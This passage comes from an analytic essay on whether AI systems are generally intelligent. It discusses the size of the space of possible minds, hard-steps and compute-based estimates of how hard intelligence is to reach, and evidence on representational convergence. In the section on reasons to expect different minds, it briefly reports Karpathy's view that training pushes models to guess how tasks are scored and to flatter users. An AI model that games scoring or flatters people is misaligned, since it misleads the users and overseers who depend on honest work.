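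New proofs are harder to judge. If 1,000 copies of a model work for a month at ten times human speed, they do more than 800 years of work, so even a famous proof might come from an enormous number of ordinary attempts. Quattrociocchi and colleagues, following the mathematician Terence Tao, attributed early AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős to rapid search and new combinations of known techniques. They added that some of those problems had stayed open because they were obscure. Obscurity doesn't explain why Navier–Stokes stayed open, since many specialists had tried to solve it. Speed may have contributed much there too, but at least one attempt had to contain the right ideas. Human mathematicians also search, fail and recombine known methods, so finding a proof this way doesn't disqualify a system from being generally intelligent.

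Repeated attempts explain less of the physics results. Each system ran once on each problem and had no answer key, so it could revise its work within the run but couldn't keep submitting answers until one was right. In the ARC games, Astra usually needed fewer actions than the median person, so it didn't win by trying more moves, but it may have benefited from much more computation between moves. Extra reasoning does little to reduce visual errors, which suggests that running the same models faster wouldn't reduce them much either.

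A contributor to Leiter Reports compares AI to a projectile fired from a huge cannon, which goes fast and far but doesn't show that we have achieved bird flight. The contributor suggests comparing machines and people on equal energy and space. That would be a good test of efficiency, but aeroplanes fly even though they use far more energy than birds. The projectile falls short of bird flight because it can't steer or take off again, and extra energy wouldn't change that.

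Speed is also not completely separate from intelligence. Kenny Easwaran points out on Daily Nous that a universal computer can run any program that another computer can, but often much more slowly. If intelligence means responding well to circumstances, an answer that arrives too late may not be intelligent. Premise 3 only requires a system to match human quality across enough tasks, so great speed doesn't make up for missing abilities or justify discounting the ones the system has.

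### What new results could settle

Gilestro proposes asking sceptics what evidence would change their minds. Their answer should describe a test that someone could run, apply the same standard to people and animals, and stay fixed once the results are in. Most of the objections have one version that meets these conditions and another that doesn't.

| Objection | What could answer it | Version that no result could answer |
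|---|---|---|
| Look-up table | Solutions that nobody could have stored in advance | Performance can't define intelligence |
| Stochastic parrot | Success on problems unlike the training examples | A system could solve every problem and still lack "real" understanding |
| Known mechanism | Internal methods that carry over to new tasks | Behaviour with a known mechanism isn't intelligent |
| Human tests | Reliable success on variants and related tasks | Success counts as evidence only when a person achieves it |
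| Data and learning | Learning new skills from few examples and keeping them for months | Learning from so much text disqualifies a system, whatever it can do now |
| Goals and bodies | Adaptive work in unfamiliar places, including physical ones | Only a living organism can be intelligent |
| Speed | Expert results with a human expert's time and number of attempts | None |

New results have answered the testable versions of the first two objections and partly answered the objections about mechanism, human tests and speed. The objections about lasting learning and physical work remain largely open.

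Gilestro treats it as a warning sign when no evidence could change a sceptic's mind. That is right for claims about what a particular system can do, but Block's claim is about what "intelligence" means, and a thought experiment is a proper way to test a definition. Sceptics can also claim that intelligence, by definition, requires a living organism or "real" understanding, but they should then explain why, and they can't present the claim as a discovery about AI.

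Defenders of premise 3 also need to say in advance which tasks a generally intelligent system must be able to do and how often it may fail at them. Otherwise they can dismiss every absurd error as "strange intelligence", and no failure could count against their claim either.

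## What the space of possible minds is and what its size could mean

Premise 5 is the further claim that the space of possible minds is large. Even if today's systems are generally intelligent, we can't judge that claim without knowing what the space contains and how its size could be measured. The writers who popularized the idea of such a space used it to argue for different conclusions, which didn't all require the space to be large in the same sense.

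### From Sloman to Yampolskiy

The phrase "space of possible minds" comes from *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984) by the computer scientist Aaron Sloman. Sloman wanted researchers to stop looking for one boundary between things with minds and things without. He describes a space with many discontinuities and "not two but many extremes", in passages that Philip Ball quotes in *The Book of Minds* (2022). He proposed surveying what different systems can do, such as modelling other systems, drawing logical inferences or putting off a goal, and then explaining how each system does it. This project requires a varied space with many sharp divisions, but it doesn't depend on how big the space is.

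In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Murray Shanahan (2018) takes the space of possible minds to include those that evolved on Earth, extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that people might build. Ball (2026), in a talk with the same title, uses the idea to argue against treating the human mind as the standard for all others.

The size of the space matters more in Yudkowsky's *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008). Its map shows all humans as a tiny dot, and most of the rest is minds unlike anything that could develop from us. Yudkowsky was warning against asking what "AIs" will do, as if they were a single tribe. He wrote that two AI designs might be less similar to each other than a person is to a petunia. Two AI designs need not share any inherited parts, whereas people, petunias and bacteria all rely on nearly the same molecular machine,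 ATP synthase, because evolution seldom changes a part that many other parts depend on.

Phil Goetz, a commenter on the essay, agreed that the space is very large but rejected this argument for it. He pointed out that things can share a building block without being similar overall. Every English document contains the word "the", but this doesn't make *Hamlet* more like an English restaurant menu than like a foreign play. Another commenter asked what Yudkowsky meant by a "mind", since he counted human brains and excluded natural selection without defining the difference.

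Yudkowsky also argued that if we consider only minds whose descriptions fit in a trillion bits, a claim about all of them has 2^(1 trillion) chances to be false, and a claim that at least one of them has some property has as many chances to be true. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* restates the argument with a billion yes-or-no design choices, and adds that we can still ask what most designs would be like.

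This is a good reason to distrust confident claims about what no AI could ever do. But a large number of cases doesn't guarantee an exception. There are infinitely many even numbers above 2, and none of them is prime, because they are all divisible by 2. Similarly, if some law of computation required every intelligent system to have a certain property, no design would lack it, however many designs were possible.

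In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) treats minds as programs, so each mind corresponds to a whole number written in binary. To show that there are infinitely many, he imagines copying a mind whose favourite number is N and changing the copy's favourite number to N + 1. Repeating this produces a new mind every time. Another proof adds a delay after each step of a mind's computation, one nanosecond for the first mind, two for the second, and so on.

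Yampolskiy used these arguments to propose a new science of minds, which he expected to reveal the "inhumanity of most possible minds". An infinite number of possible minds would not be enough to justify the word "most", because the share of an infinite list that has some property can depend on the order of the list. In the usual order, half of the whole numbers are even. If we list two odd numbers for every even one (1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on), every number still appears exactly once, but only a third of the list is even.

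*Artificial Fun* (2016) makes a similar leap. It starts from a vast space of minds and the limited number of algorithms that human minds can perform, and concludes that most possible minds are more intelligent than humans. Those premises fit the opposite conclusion equally well. For example, Yampolskiy's delays would also produce infinitely many minds that take a year over every step.

### What a count of designs counts

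There can be far more possible designs than possible minds. For example, a neural network with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each has 2^(1.6 trillion) possible settings, a number with about 480 billion digits. Almost all of these settings would produce noise.

Many of the rest are the same model written differently. If we swap two units in a hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) and each keeps all its incoming and outgoing connections, the next layer adds up the same numbers in a different order. *Dynamic Neural Graph Encoding of Inference Processes in Deep Weight Space* (2026) states that any reordering of a layer's hidden units leaves the network's function unchanged if the weights move with them. A layer of 1,000 different units has 1000! orders, so about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷ settings compute the same function.

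Szymanski, McCane and Albert (2018), in *The effect of the choice of neural network depth and breadth*, studied networks small enough to count every possible setting of their weights. One had four hidden units in a single layer and 12 weights, each either 1 or −1, which gives 2¹², or 4,096, settings, or 330 if the order of the units is ignored. When the researchers ran these networks on a range of inputs, they found only 25 to 125 different functions, depending on the formula that turned a unit's input into its output. A network with two layers of two units also had 12 weights, and so the same 4,096 settings, but it produced 67 to 573 functions.

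In a large model, treating reordered copies as the same model divides 2^(1.6 trillion) by 1000!, which lowers the exponent by only about 8,500. Ignoring small differences between weights lowers it more. Developers often round 16-bit weights to 8 bits with little effect on a model's behaviour. Each rounded value stands for roughly 2⁸ original values, so a model with 100 billion weights has something like 2^(800 billion) near-copies.

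The number of distinguishable functions is probably still enormous after we allow for all this. But two functions can differ without being different kinds of mind. For example, two copies of a model that have learned different price lists give different answers, and so do two of Yampolskiy's minds with different favourite numbers. To count kinds of mind, we first have to decide which differences matter.

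### Four meanings of "large"

The space of possible minds could be large in at least four senses. It could contain many minds, or minds that differ greatly from one another. Intelligent designs could make up a large share of all designs, or a realistic search could find many different minds.

The number of possible minds depends on when two designs count as the same mind. If behaviour decides this, all the reorderings of a network are one mind. If origin matters too, two separately trained models are two minds even if they always give the same answers. Someone who classifies minds only by their goals might group a chess program with a human player during a game, but separate two otherwise identical agents with different goals.

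The *extent* of the space, or how far apart its minds lie, depends on how we measure distance. In conversation, a language model is obviously closer to a person than an octopus is. The octopus is probably closer in goals, since it looks for food and avoids injury. In internal structure, it at least has neurons and a body, as a person does. Origin gives no clear answer, because people and octopuses share a distant ancestor, while the model learned from text that people wrote. The comparison with the petunia has the same difficulty, since a person is closer to a petunia in molecular machinery but closer to a chatbot in conversation.

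Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, show how much where systems sit on a map depends on the choice of axes. They drew several maps of natural and artificial systems, and they say the first gives only relative positions, so we can't measure distances on it. Another map places systems by computational complexity, interaction with each other, and agency, which is roughly how much a system's own choices affect whether it continues to exist. On that map, artificial systems cluster at high complexity and low agency, far from animals, partly because people can copy, pause or restart them without loss. If the axes were vocabulary and skill at arithmetic, language models would be much closer to people than any animal is.

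The space could also be wide in one respect and narrow in another. Yampolskiy mentions Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that a system can combine any level of intelligence with any goals. If this is right, possible minds differ enormously in their goals, even if all the intelligent ones reason in much the same way.

The share of designs that are intelligent depends on how we assign probabilities to designs. We could treat every setting of a network's weights as equally likely, or use the distribution from which developers draw the starting weights. We could also use the prior from Solomonoff induction, which gives shorter programs higher probability. The share of intelligent programs would then depend heavily on how short an intelligent program can be, which nobody knows.

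*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates the chance that random starting weights for Pythia 31M, a very small language model, would already behave almost exactly like the trained model. The estimate is about 1 in 10^(360 million), roughly the chance of correctly guessing a particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row. The researchers don't know how close this is to the true value. The estimate also covers only networks that behave like this particular model, so the chance of drawing some equally good model could be much higher.

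Yet developers routinely train models like Pythia, because training improves one network step by step instead of drawing networks at random until one works. *Reachability* therefore depends not only on how rare the target is, but also on where the search starts, what guides it and how long it can run.

In comments on MinibearRex's 2012 repost of Yudkowsky's essay, one reader distinguished the practically boundless set of possible AIs from the much smaller set that tens of thousands of researchers could soon build, but added that even the smaller set might be spread over a large region. Another pointed out that the odds of someone creating a particular kind of AI are almost unrelated to its share of the space, because people choose what to build. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, finds a similar confusion in writing about AI risk, where people often treat arguments that a disaster is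 possible as if they showed that it was likely.

A design's share of the space may still affect how easily training reaches it. According to the *volume hypothesis*, when many networks fit the training data about equally well, training tends to find the kinds that take up more of the space of weights. Scherlis and Belrose tested one prediction of this hypothesis on image classifiers and found, as predicted, that a network deliberately trained to perform badly on some held-out images took up less volume than a normally trained one. They consider the evidence broadly consistent with the hypothesis but say that it needs more testing. If the hypothesis is right, a design's share affects which of the successful networks training finds, even though the huge majority of useless networks doesn't prevent training from succeeding.

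### From an easy search to a large space

Whether the ease of reaching general intelligence (premise 4) supports premise 5 depends on what "large" means. If it refers to the number of minds, premise 5 is true but doesn't depend on language models, since the argument from favourite numbers would have worked just as well before they existed. If it refers to the share of designs that are intelligent, the success of training is only weak evidence for it, because training can find extremely rare networks. The argument is more interesting if "large" means that possible minds lie far apart or that realistic searches can reach many different kinds of mind.

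The distance between a new mind and known minds puts a lower limit on the size of the space. Suppose that all known animal minds lie within one unit of each other on some scale, and a language model lies ten units away from them. The space is then at least ten units across, but it could be 11 units across or a billion. If the model lies only half a unit from people, perhaps because it learned from their writing, the lower limit doesn't rise. Supporting Karpathy's picture of animal intelligence as a small cloud therefore requires evidence that language models lie far from that cloud, however easy they were to produce.

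Empty regions on a map are also hard to interpret. Solé and colleagues say the region for complex machines that hold rich conversations with people stayed mostly empty until language models arrived. That gap existed because nobody had yet built such a machine. They think much of the empty space on their map of systems without nervous systems may likewise contain designs that neither evolution nor engineers have tried. But they attribute some gaps to physical constraints, so filling one doesn't show that we could fill the others.

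The share of possible designs that are intelligent doesn't determine how easily a search can find one. Suppose only ten of a million designs are intelligent, but small improvements lead to one of the ten from 90% of starting points. Intelligence is then very rare but easy to reach. If instead half of the million designs are intelligent, but every available starting point leads to a dead end before reaching any of them, the search never finds intelligence even though it is common.

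Success can still be some evidence that the space is large. Suppose we start out thinking that a large space and a small one are equally likely, and that a search like ours would succeed 90% of the time in the large one and 60% in the small one. A success then raises the probability that the space is large from 50% to 60%. If we expect the search to do equally well in both, the probability stays at 50%.

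A search could even be more likely to succeed because there is only one kind of intelligence to find. *The Singular Intelligence Hypothesis*, a blog post that plays with Sloman's idea, suggests that any system with enough computing power will inevitably develop the same general form of intelligence, whatever its origin or physical structure. This would be the most extreme form of convergence, and would make premise 4 true and the intelligent part of the space small. The post cites how familiar ChatGPT seems as support, but concedes that a model might seem familiar only because it was trained on human text. To test this hypothesis against premise 5, we would have to know both how easily different searches produce minds and how much those minds differ.

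## What the success of prediction says about how hard general intelligence is to reach

Premise 4 is that general intelligence turned out not to be hard to reach. People argued for a similar conclusion from evolution long before language models existed. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, they reasoned, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects achieved before people did.

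### A success that every observer would see

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out a gap in this argument. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, everyone who asks how hard it was to evolve will live on a planet where it did. Because of this *observation selection effect*, evolution's success looks the same to us whether it was nearly certain or nearly impossible.

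How much the effect matters depends on an unsettled question about probability. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin toss that creates ten people if it lands heads and 1,000 if it lands tails. One of these people, knowing only this, has to guess how the coin landed. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, people should reason as if they were a random sample of the observers who exist. There would be observers either way, so the odds stay even. Under the *self-indication assumption*, a person's existence is evidence for the outcome with more people, so tails is 100 times as likely as heads.

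Under the self-sampling assumption, our existence is no evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve, while under the self-indication assumption it is overwhelming evidence. Someone who accepts self-indication, and who starts with even odds between intelligence evolving easily and its having a one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of evolving, should end up thinking the first is 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the second. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little observation.

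Our existence guarantees only that intelligence evolved here once, yet clever animals evolved on several separate branches. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses still evolved good memories and tool use. Crows and elephants became clever separately too. So evolving a fairly clever animal from a simple nervous system is probably not extremely hard. This evidence doesn't show how hard it is to get from there to the human level, because no other living species has done it, and octopus brains may work in a way that couldn't be extended that far. The wormlike ancestor may also have had some improbable feature that all the later brains needed.

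### Hard steps

The timing of evolution is also evidence about how hard intelligence is to reach. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that people took about as long to appear, within a factor of about two, as the Sun's stable phase will last. Nothing obvious connects the two. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. If it usually takes far longer, it will appear on very few planets, and tend to appear late on those. Carter concluded that intelligent life is rare.

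His *hard-steps model* assumes that evolution has to pass through a few steps, each of which would take longer on average than the planet stays habitable. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the average time of the last step on the lucky planets that complete all n of them:

time of last step = habitable lifetime × n / (n + 1)

People appeared roughly 80% of the way through Earth's habitable lifetime, which fits four steps (n = 4). Watson then allows for delays after a step, such as the hundreds of millions of years between the first oxygen-producing photosynthesis and an atmosphere with much oxygen. With 1.5 billion years of delays, the best fit falls to two or three steps. His candidates are oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, and the combination of traits that separates people from other animals.

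We can't tell how hard each step was from its date. Shulman and Bostrom quote an example from the economist Robin Hanson, in which people have an hour to open five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about those who succeed. In those successes, a lock that takes 100 hours on average will seem to have taken about as long as one that takes an hour, because we don't hear about the slow attempts.

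*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) proposes that there may have been no hard steps. A step can look unique because the other lineages that took it died out, or because the first species to take it kept others from taking it. People may have appeared late because the Earth took billions of years to become suitable for them. Mills and colleagues present this as a testable alternative to Carter's model and don't claim to have refuted it. Watson considers the alternative defensible and suggests that finding oxygen-rich atmospheres with signs of life on other planets would count against hard steps.

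Engineers can skip most of the candidate steps, since a computer runs on electricity and doesn't need cells. The human step matters most for premise 4, but whether it was unlikely is disputed. Watson counts it as unlikely because he sees no fundamental reason a technological species couldn't have evolved at any time in the last 500 million years. Mills and colleagues doubt that human intelligence is so distinctive, because tool use, problem solving and social learning all occur in other animals, and our ancestors may have driven similarly intelligent species to extinction. Evolutionary history therefore rules out some ways intelligence could be hard to reach, but doesn't settle how hard it is.

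### How much computation it took

Machine learning provides a different kind of evidence, because our existence didn't depend on its success. If next-token prediction had produced nothing better than autocomplete, researchers would still have been here to observe that.

Before next-token prediction succeeded, one way to judge how hard general intelligence would be to reach was to estimate the computation required. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) tried to forecast when developers could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning roughly AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She compared the number of basic arithmetic operations needed with the number performed in several biological processes. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and takes a billion seconds, or about 32 years, to reach its most productive age, a human lifetime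 comes to 10²⁴ operations. At the other extreme, she estimated that all nervous systems since the first neurons have performed about 10⁴¹ operations. According to CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, that figure assumes about 10²¹ ancestors alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks training compute, estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, the most of any model with a public estimate. Some newer models have probably used more, since companies rarely publish their figures and the largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year.

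| Cotra's estimate | Operations | Compared with Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁴ | 500 times less |
| Lifetime estimate, adjusted for less efficient machines | 10²⁸ | 20 times more |
| Brain-sized network, quick feedback | 10³¹ | 20,000 times more |
| Brain-sized network, feedback after about a year | 10³⁸ | 200 billion times more |
| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 200 trillion times more |

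Cotra doubted that a lifetime was the right comparison. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, had been trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text without being transformative, and babies may inherit useful assumptions about the world from evolution. But if today's systems are generally intelligent, developers reached general intelligence with an amount of computation near the bottom of her range. How much computation it takes is still unknown if the definition requires learning as efficiently as a person does.

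The evolution figure was not a firm upper limit. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists a correction of up to a factor of a million for selection effects, because if Earth was lucky, one rerun of its history might not produce intelligence again. Simulating the animals' surroundings could add far more. Shulman and Bostrom had estimated that even a century of steady improvement in computers wouldn't be enough to replay evolution by brute force. Developers didn't have to replay it, because training on next-token prediction changes all of a network's weights in a direction that reduces its error, while natural selection depends on random changes that happen to help.

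### What researchers expected

Cotra's forecast centred on the 2050s. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander reports that by February the dates under discussion ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, except among people who expected current methods to fail. He attributes the error mainly to Cotra's estimate of growth in effective computation, which combines more hardware with more efficient methods. Cotra expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of more than 200. When another forecaster put the measured growth into a later version of the model, its forecast was 2030.

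This shift supports premise 4 less than it seems to. The date moved mainly because developers were progressing faster, which doesn't show that less progress was needed. The amount needed remains uncertain. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply by someone who had made similar estimates, reports that different reasonable assumptions changed the answers by more than a factor of 1,000.

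The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed researchers for a report on the future of the field. Of those surveyed, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI (The Decoder, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*). More than 60% thought that human-like reasoning would need a large symbolic component. Of the 475 respondents, 67% were from universities and 19% from companies (van der Weij, *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*).

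The results of 2026 don't clearly prove the majority wrong, because developers did more than scale up what they had in early 2025, and AGI hasn't arrived on the stricter definitions. But anyone who accepts premise 3 on a looser definition must conclude that most of these experts misjudged how far methods like these could go. It remains unclear how much such a surprise should change our view of how hard general intelligence is to reach.

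### One success, and the attempts behind it

Suppose that general intelligence is either easy to reach, in which case half of all serious approaches succeed, or hard, in which case one in 20 does. (The numbers are invented, but they show how the reasoning works.) If we pick one approach at random and it succeeds, the evidence favours "easy" by

0.5 / 0.05 = 10 to 1

Someone who started with even odds should now be 91% confident that general intelligence is easy to reach.

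But nobody picked next-token prediction at random. People discuss it because it worked. Suppose that researchers tried 20 approaches and we would have discussed whichever one succeeded. What we have learned is then only that at least one did. The probability of that is

- 1 − 0.5²⁰, or almost exactly 1, if general intelligence is easy
- 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64, if it is hard

The ratio falls to about 1.6 to 1, which would raise even odds to only 61%.

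This calculation assumes that the 20 approaches are independent, so that once we know whether the problem is easy or hard, the failure of one gives no information about the others. Real approaches share hardware, mathematics and often the same kind of network. If the 20 fell into five groups of four that always succeeded or failed together, they would count as only five attempts, and the ratio would be about 4.3 to 1. If all 20 succeeded or failed together, the ratio would return to 10 to 1. Successes can be dependent too. Epoch AI projects about 30 models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, but if nearly all of them use the same basic method, the later successes add little evidence to the first.

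The approaches that failed are also evidence. Each one that had a fair chance and failed multiplies the odds for "easy" by 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. Three such failures reduce the original odds of 10 to 1 to about 1.5 to 1, and a fourth makes "hard" more likely than "easy".

Many of AI's past disappointments may not have been fair trials. Researchers tested hand-written rules and early neural networks on computers far too weak to train a modern language model. Next-token prediction would have failed on those machines too. An approach that has never had comparable computing power and data therefore doesn't count as a failure in the calculation.

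The survey helps with the problem of picking winners, because it asked about current approaches before the results of 2026 were known. By the numbers above, a researcher who gave "easy" a 20% chance would have given any one approach a 14% chance of success, and could honestly have answered "unlikely". After a success, the same researcher should give "easy" 71% if the approach was effectively chosen in advance, but only 28% if it was noticed among 20 because it succeeded. The right figure is probably in between, because the survey singled out current approaches ahead of time, but they were already the front-runners by 2025.

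### Easy to copy or easy to originate

The most serious objection to premise 4 is that people wrote much of the training data, and they could do so only because evolution had given them brains and earlier generations had given them languages, mathematics and science. A model that learns from this data may show that intelligence is easy to copy once it exists, without showing anything about how easy it is to originate.

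The computation used to train a model doesn't include the work of writing its training text, and a rough calculation suggests that this work was larger. Suppose that people wrote 10 trillion tokens of the text at one token per second. By Cotra's estimate for the brain, their brains performed about 10²⁸ operations while writing it, or 20 times as many as the training of Grok 4 required. That doesn't include the years they spent learning what to write, or the evolution of their brains.

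A success is evidence that intelligence is easy to originate only if it was more likely in that case than if intelligence is hard to originate. If copying from text had a 50% chance of working either way, the likelihood ratio is 1 to 1 and the success is not evidence for either view. Defenders of premise 4 have three main replies.

**Some systems learn without human examples.** AlphaGo Zero mastered Go without any human games, and its successor AlphaZero did the same with chess and the Japanese game shogi. This shows that a simple learning process can develop great skill on its own. But these games have fixed rules and clear results, and nobody has yet produced broad competence this way. Even DeepSeek's R1-Zero started from a base model pretrained on human text. A system that became generally intelligent by learning from video and its own actions, like the one LeCun hopes to build, would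 be a much stronger answer to the objection than any system that plays board games.

**AI systems have gone beyond the people whose work they were trained on.** The chess models that outplayed the people in their training data still relied on good moves that those players collectively knew. The Navier–Stokes proof is better evidence, because nobody had the proof to copy. It shows that training on human work can produce a system that can extend that work. The system still began with centuries of human mathematics, including the problem itself and methods for attacking it. This evidence refutes the claim that the systems *only* copy, but it leaves open whether they could have started without human work.

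**People learn from culture too.** No child invents arithmetic or physics alone, and a person who grew up without language or teaching would fail most of the tests that AI systems now pass. If learning from other minds disqualified a machine from being intelligent, it would disqualify us as well. This is a good defence of premise 3 but a weaker one of premise 4, because humanity as a whole had no earlier civilisation to learn from. Our ancestors built culture from almost nothing, and no AI system has done anything comparable.

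Exposure to a culture isn't enough to learn it, since a dog can live among people for years without learning to read. Among other things, evolution had to produce a brain that could absorb a culture. Developers have now built something that absorbs much of one, starting from random weights and a general-purpose network, although it needs far more text than a child does. If that capacity was among the hard parts of human evolution, engineers have found it easier to build than anyone could have safely assumed. The success of prediction is therefore evidence about how hard it is to build a learner, but much weaker evidence about how hard it would be to produce intelligence in a world that had none.

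### How simple the recipe is

Premise 4 also relies on the simplicity of the objective, but a short description of what a process rewards doesn't show that the process will produce intelligence quickly. The loss fits on one line. The principle of natural selection does too (organisms vary, and those that leave more offspring pass on more of their traits), yet natural selection took billions of years to produce people.

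The rest of the recipe is much longer. It includes an enormous digital library that nobody compiled for this purpose, chips that only a very advanced industry can make, and a great deal of trial and error. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes a researcher who says that companies use much of their computing power to find out which training recipes work best. Scale alone didn't guarantee success. Grok 4 was pretrained on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller competitors, and some observers suspected that it lacked the competitors' improvements in method.

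The cost of a final training run therefore understates the cost of working out how to train the model. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that spending goes to serving customers rather than research, but the total gives an idea of the scale of the industry behind a leading model.

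On the other hand, a method that was hard to find can be easy to repeat. Alexander's figures imply that the computation needed for a given result falls by about two-thirds each year, which would reduce it by a factor of 243 over five years. The fully open Olmo 3 cost less than $3 million to train, and anyone can read how its developers did it. Some complicated engineering is also inessential, since a company will pay for many small improvements that only make a model cheaper or slightly better.

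How hard general intelligence is to reach depends on who is searching and what they already have. A society with fast computers, trillions of words of its own writing and thousands of skilled engineers built broadly competent systems sooner than most experts expected, and with far less computation than evolution used. Premise 4 is well supported if it refers to such a society. But this success is only weak evidence about how often intelligence would arise on a lifeless planet, or in a computer that had no human work to learn from.

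## Whether minds made by different routes turn out alike

Language models are evidence for a large space of minds only if they differ greatly from human minds or from one another. Two systems could turn out alike because of the structure of the world they both learned about, the human data they both learned from, or a shared architecture (an arrangement of units and connections). Only similarity caused by the world's structure would lead us to expect similar minds from a source unrelated to people.

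### Reasons to expect different minds

Karpathy argues that animals and language models have different kinds of minds because different pressures shaped them. Natural selection gave animals a body to keep alive, drives for status, power and reproduction, and quick reactions such as fear and disgust. It also made them social, so they use a lot of their brainpower to understand allies and rivals. Language models first learn to imitate human text, and reinforcement learning then rewards them for completing tasks, which encourages them to guess how the task is scored. Companies also choose between versions by how much people use them, which encourages flattery. An animal that fails at one essential task may die, but a model that miscounts the letters in a word can still be a successful product. Karpathy thinks this helps explain why models' abilities are so uneven.

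He calls language models humanity's "first contact" with non-animal intelligence, but adds that their training on human text makes the case less clear. He gives good reasons to expect a difference but doesn't measure how large it is.

Yudkowsky also doubted that GPTs would think as people do, because their training task is harder than being human. But a hard task can also make minds more alike, because fewer solutions work. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument about networks that have to do many tasks at once. The argument suggests that strong models should resemble one another, and should resemble people to the extent that people have to solve the same problems.

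### Reasons to expect similar minds

Jacob Cannell, who has compared brains with artificial neural networks since at least 2015, thinks the two learn similar functions. He argues that physics allows only a narrow range of efficient solutions, and that language models learn from the output of human brains. He therefore regards a language model as a distillation of human thought, much as developers can distil a small model from a stronger one.

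A critic objected that this argument would also apply to Solomonoff induction, which could learn from the same data with the same goal of predicting it but would work nothing like a brain. Cannell replied that such a predictor would in effect contain human brains, since it would have to reproduce the people who wrote the text. But a system can contain a model of a person without thinking like that person, as a novelist can work out what a murderer would do next.

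Another critic asked about alien children raised on Earth with television and the internet. Cannell expected them to become mostly human minds in alien bodies, while the critic expected language models to be stranger than the aliens. They disagree about how much of a mind comes from what it learns rather than from the system that learns it.

*The Singular Intelligence Hypothesis* proposes that there is essentially one way to be intelligent, based partly on convergent evolution. The brains of primates, birds and octopuses evolved separately and differ in structure, yet a person can often understand what a crow or an octopus is doing. The post argues that natural selection would be unlikely to keep producing such similar intelligences if the space of intelligences were vast and complicated.

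Crows and octopuses don't learn from human text, so shared human data can't explain this likeness. Shared architecture explains less of it than it would for two language models, though all these brains use neurons. The world's structure is a plausible explanation, but so is a shared objective, because natural selection favoured finding food and avoiding predators in all these animals. People may also overestimate the likeness. We tend to recognise intelligence by looking for behaviour like our own, so we could easily overlook an intelligence that didn't need to use tools or solve puzzles.

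### How to compare two networks

Researchers can't compare the activations of two networks number by number, because the networks may have different numbers of units and use them differently. They can compare which inputs each network treats as similar. Huh and colleagues did this with images from Wikipedia and their captions, giving the images to vision models and the captions to language models. For each pair, they listed the ten images closest to the image inside the vision model and the ten captions closest to the caption inside the language model. Their score is the average share of items that appear on both lists:

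score = number of shared neighbours / 10

With 1,024 pairs, two unrelated networks would score about 0.01 by chance. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. Huh and colleagues also compared 78 vision models with one another and found that the ones that could do more tasks were more alike.

Huh and colleagues proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They named the idea after Plato, who held that the things we see are shadows of an ideal reality. The highest similarity scores between language and vision models were only about 0.16, which means the models shared fewer than two neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining difference was noise or a real disagreement.

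In one example, "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" arranged colours by how often they occur near each other in images, and obtained roughly the same layout as language models had learned from text. Both layouts resembled human colour perception. The image data contained no words, so this likeness plausibly comes from the world, although people chose what to photograph.

### Disputes about the measurements

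*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) describes two problems that can inflate scores of this kind. First, networks with more units per layer can score higher on some measures even when the networks are unrelated. Second, researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, so networks with more layers have more chances of a lucky match. Comparing 24 layers with 30, for example, gives 720 chances. To correct for these problems, Gröger, Wen and Brbić shuffled the pairs so that images went with the wrong captions, recalculated the scores, and counted only similarity above that level. The trend for larger networks to be more alike then largely disappeared on measures of the overall arrangement, but remained on measures of which items are neighbours. In their view, networks are becoming more alike in which things they place close together,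 but not in how far apart they place them.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can remove a real trend. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best pair, the overall measure still rose with the size of the language model. They also examined the claim in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) that models share a network of relations spanning the whole set of inputs. In the vision and language models they studied, about 88% of the shared links joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so this evidence mostly repeats the neighbour test.

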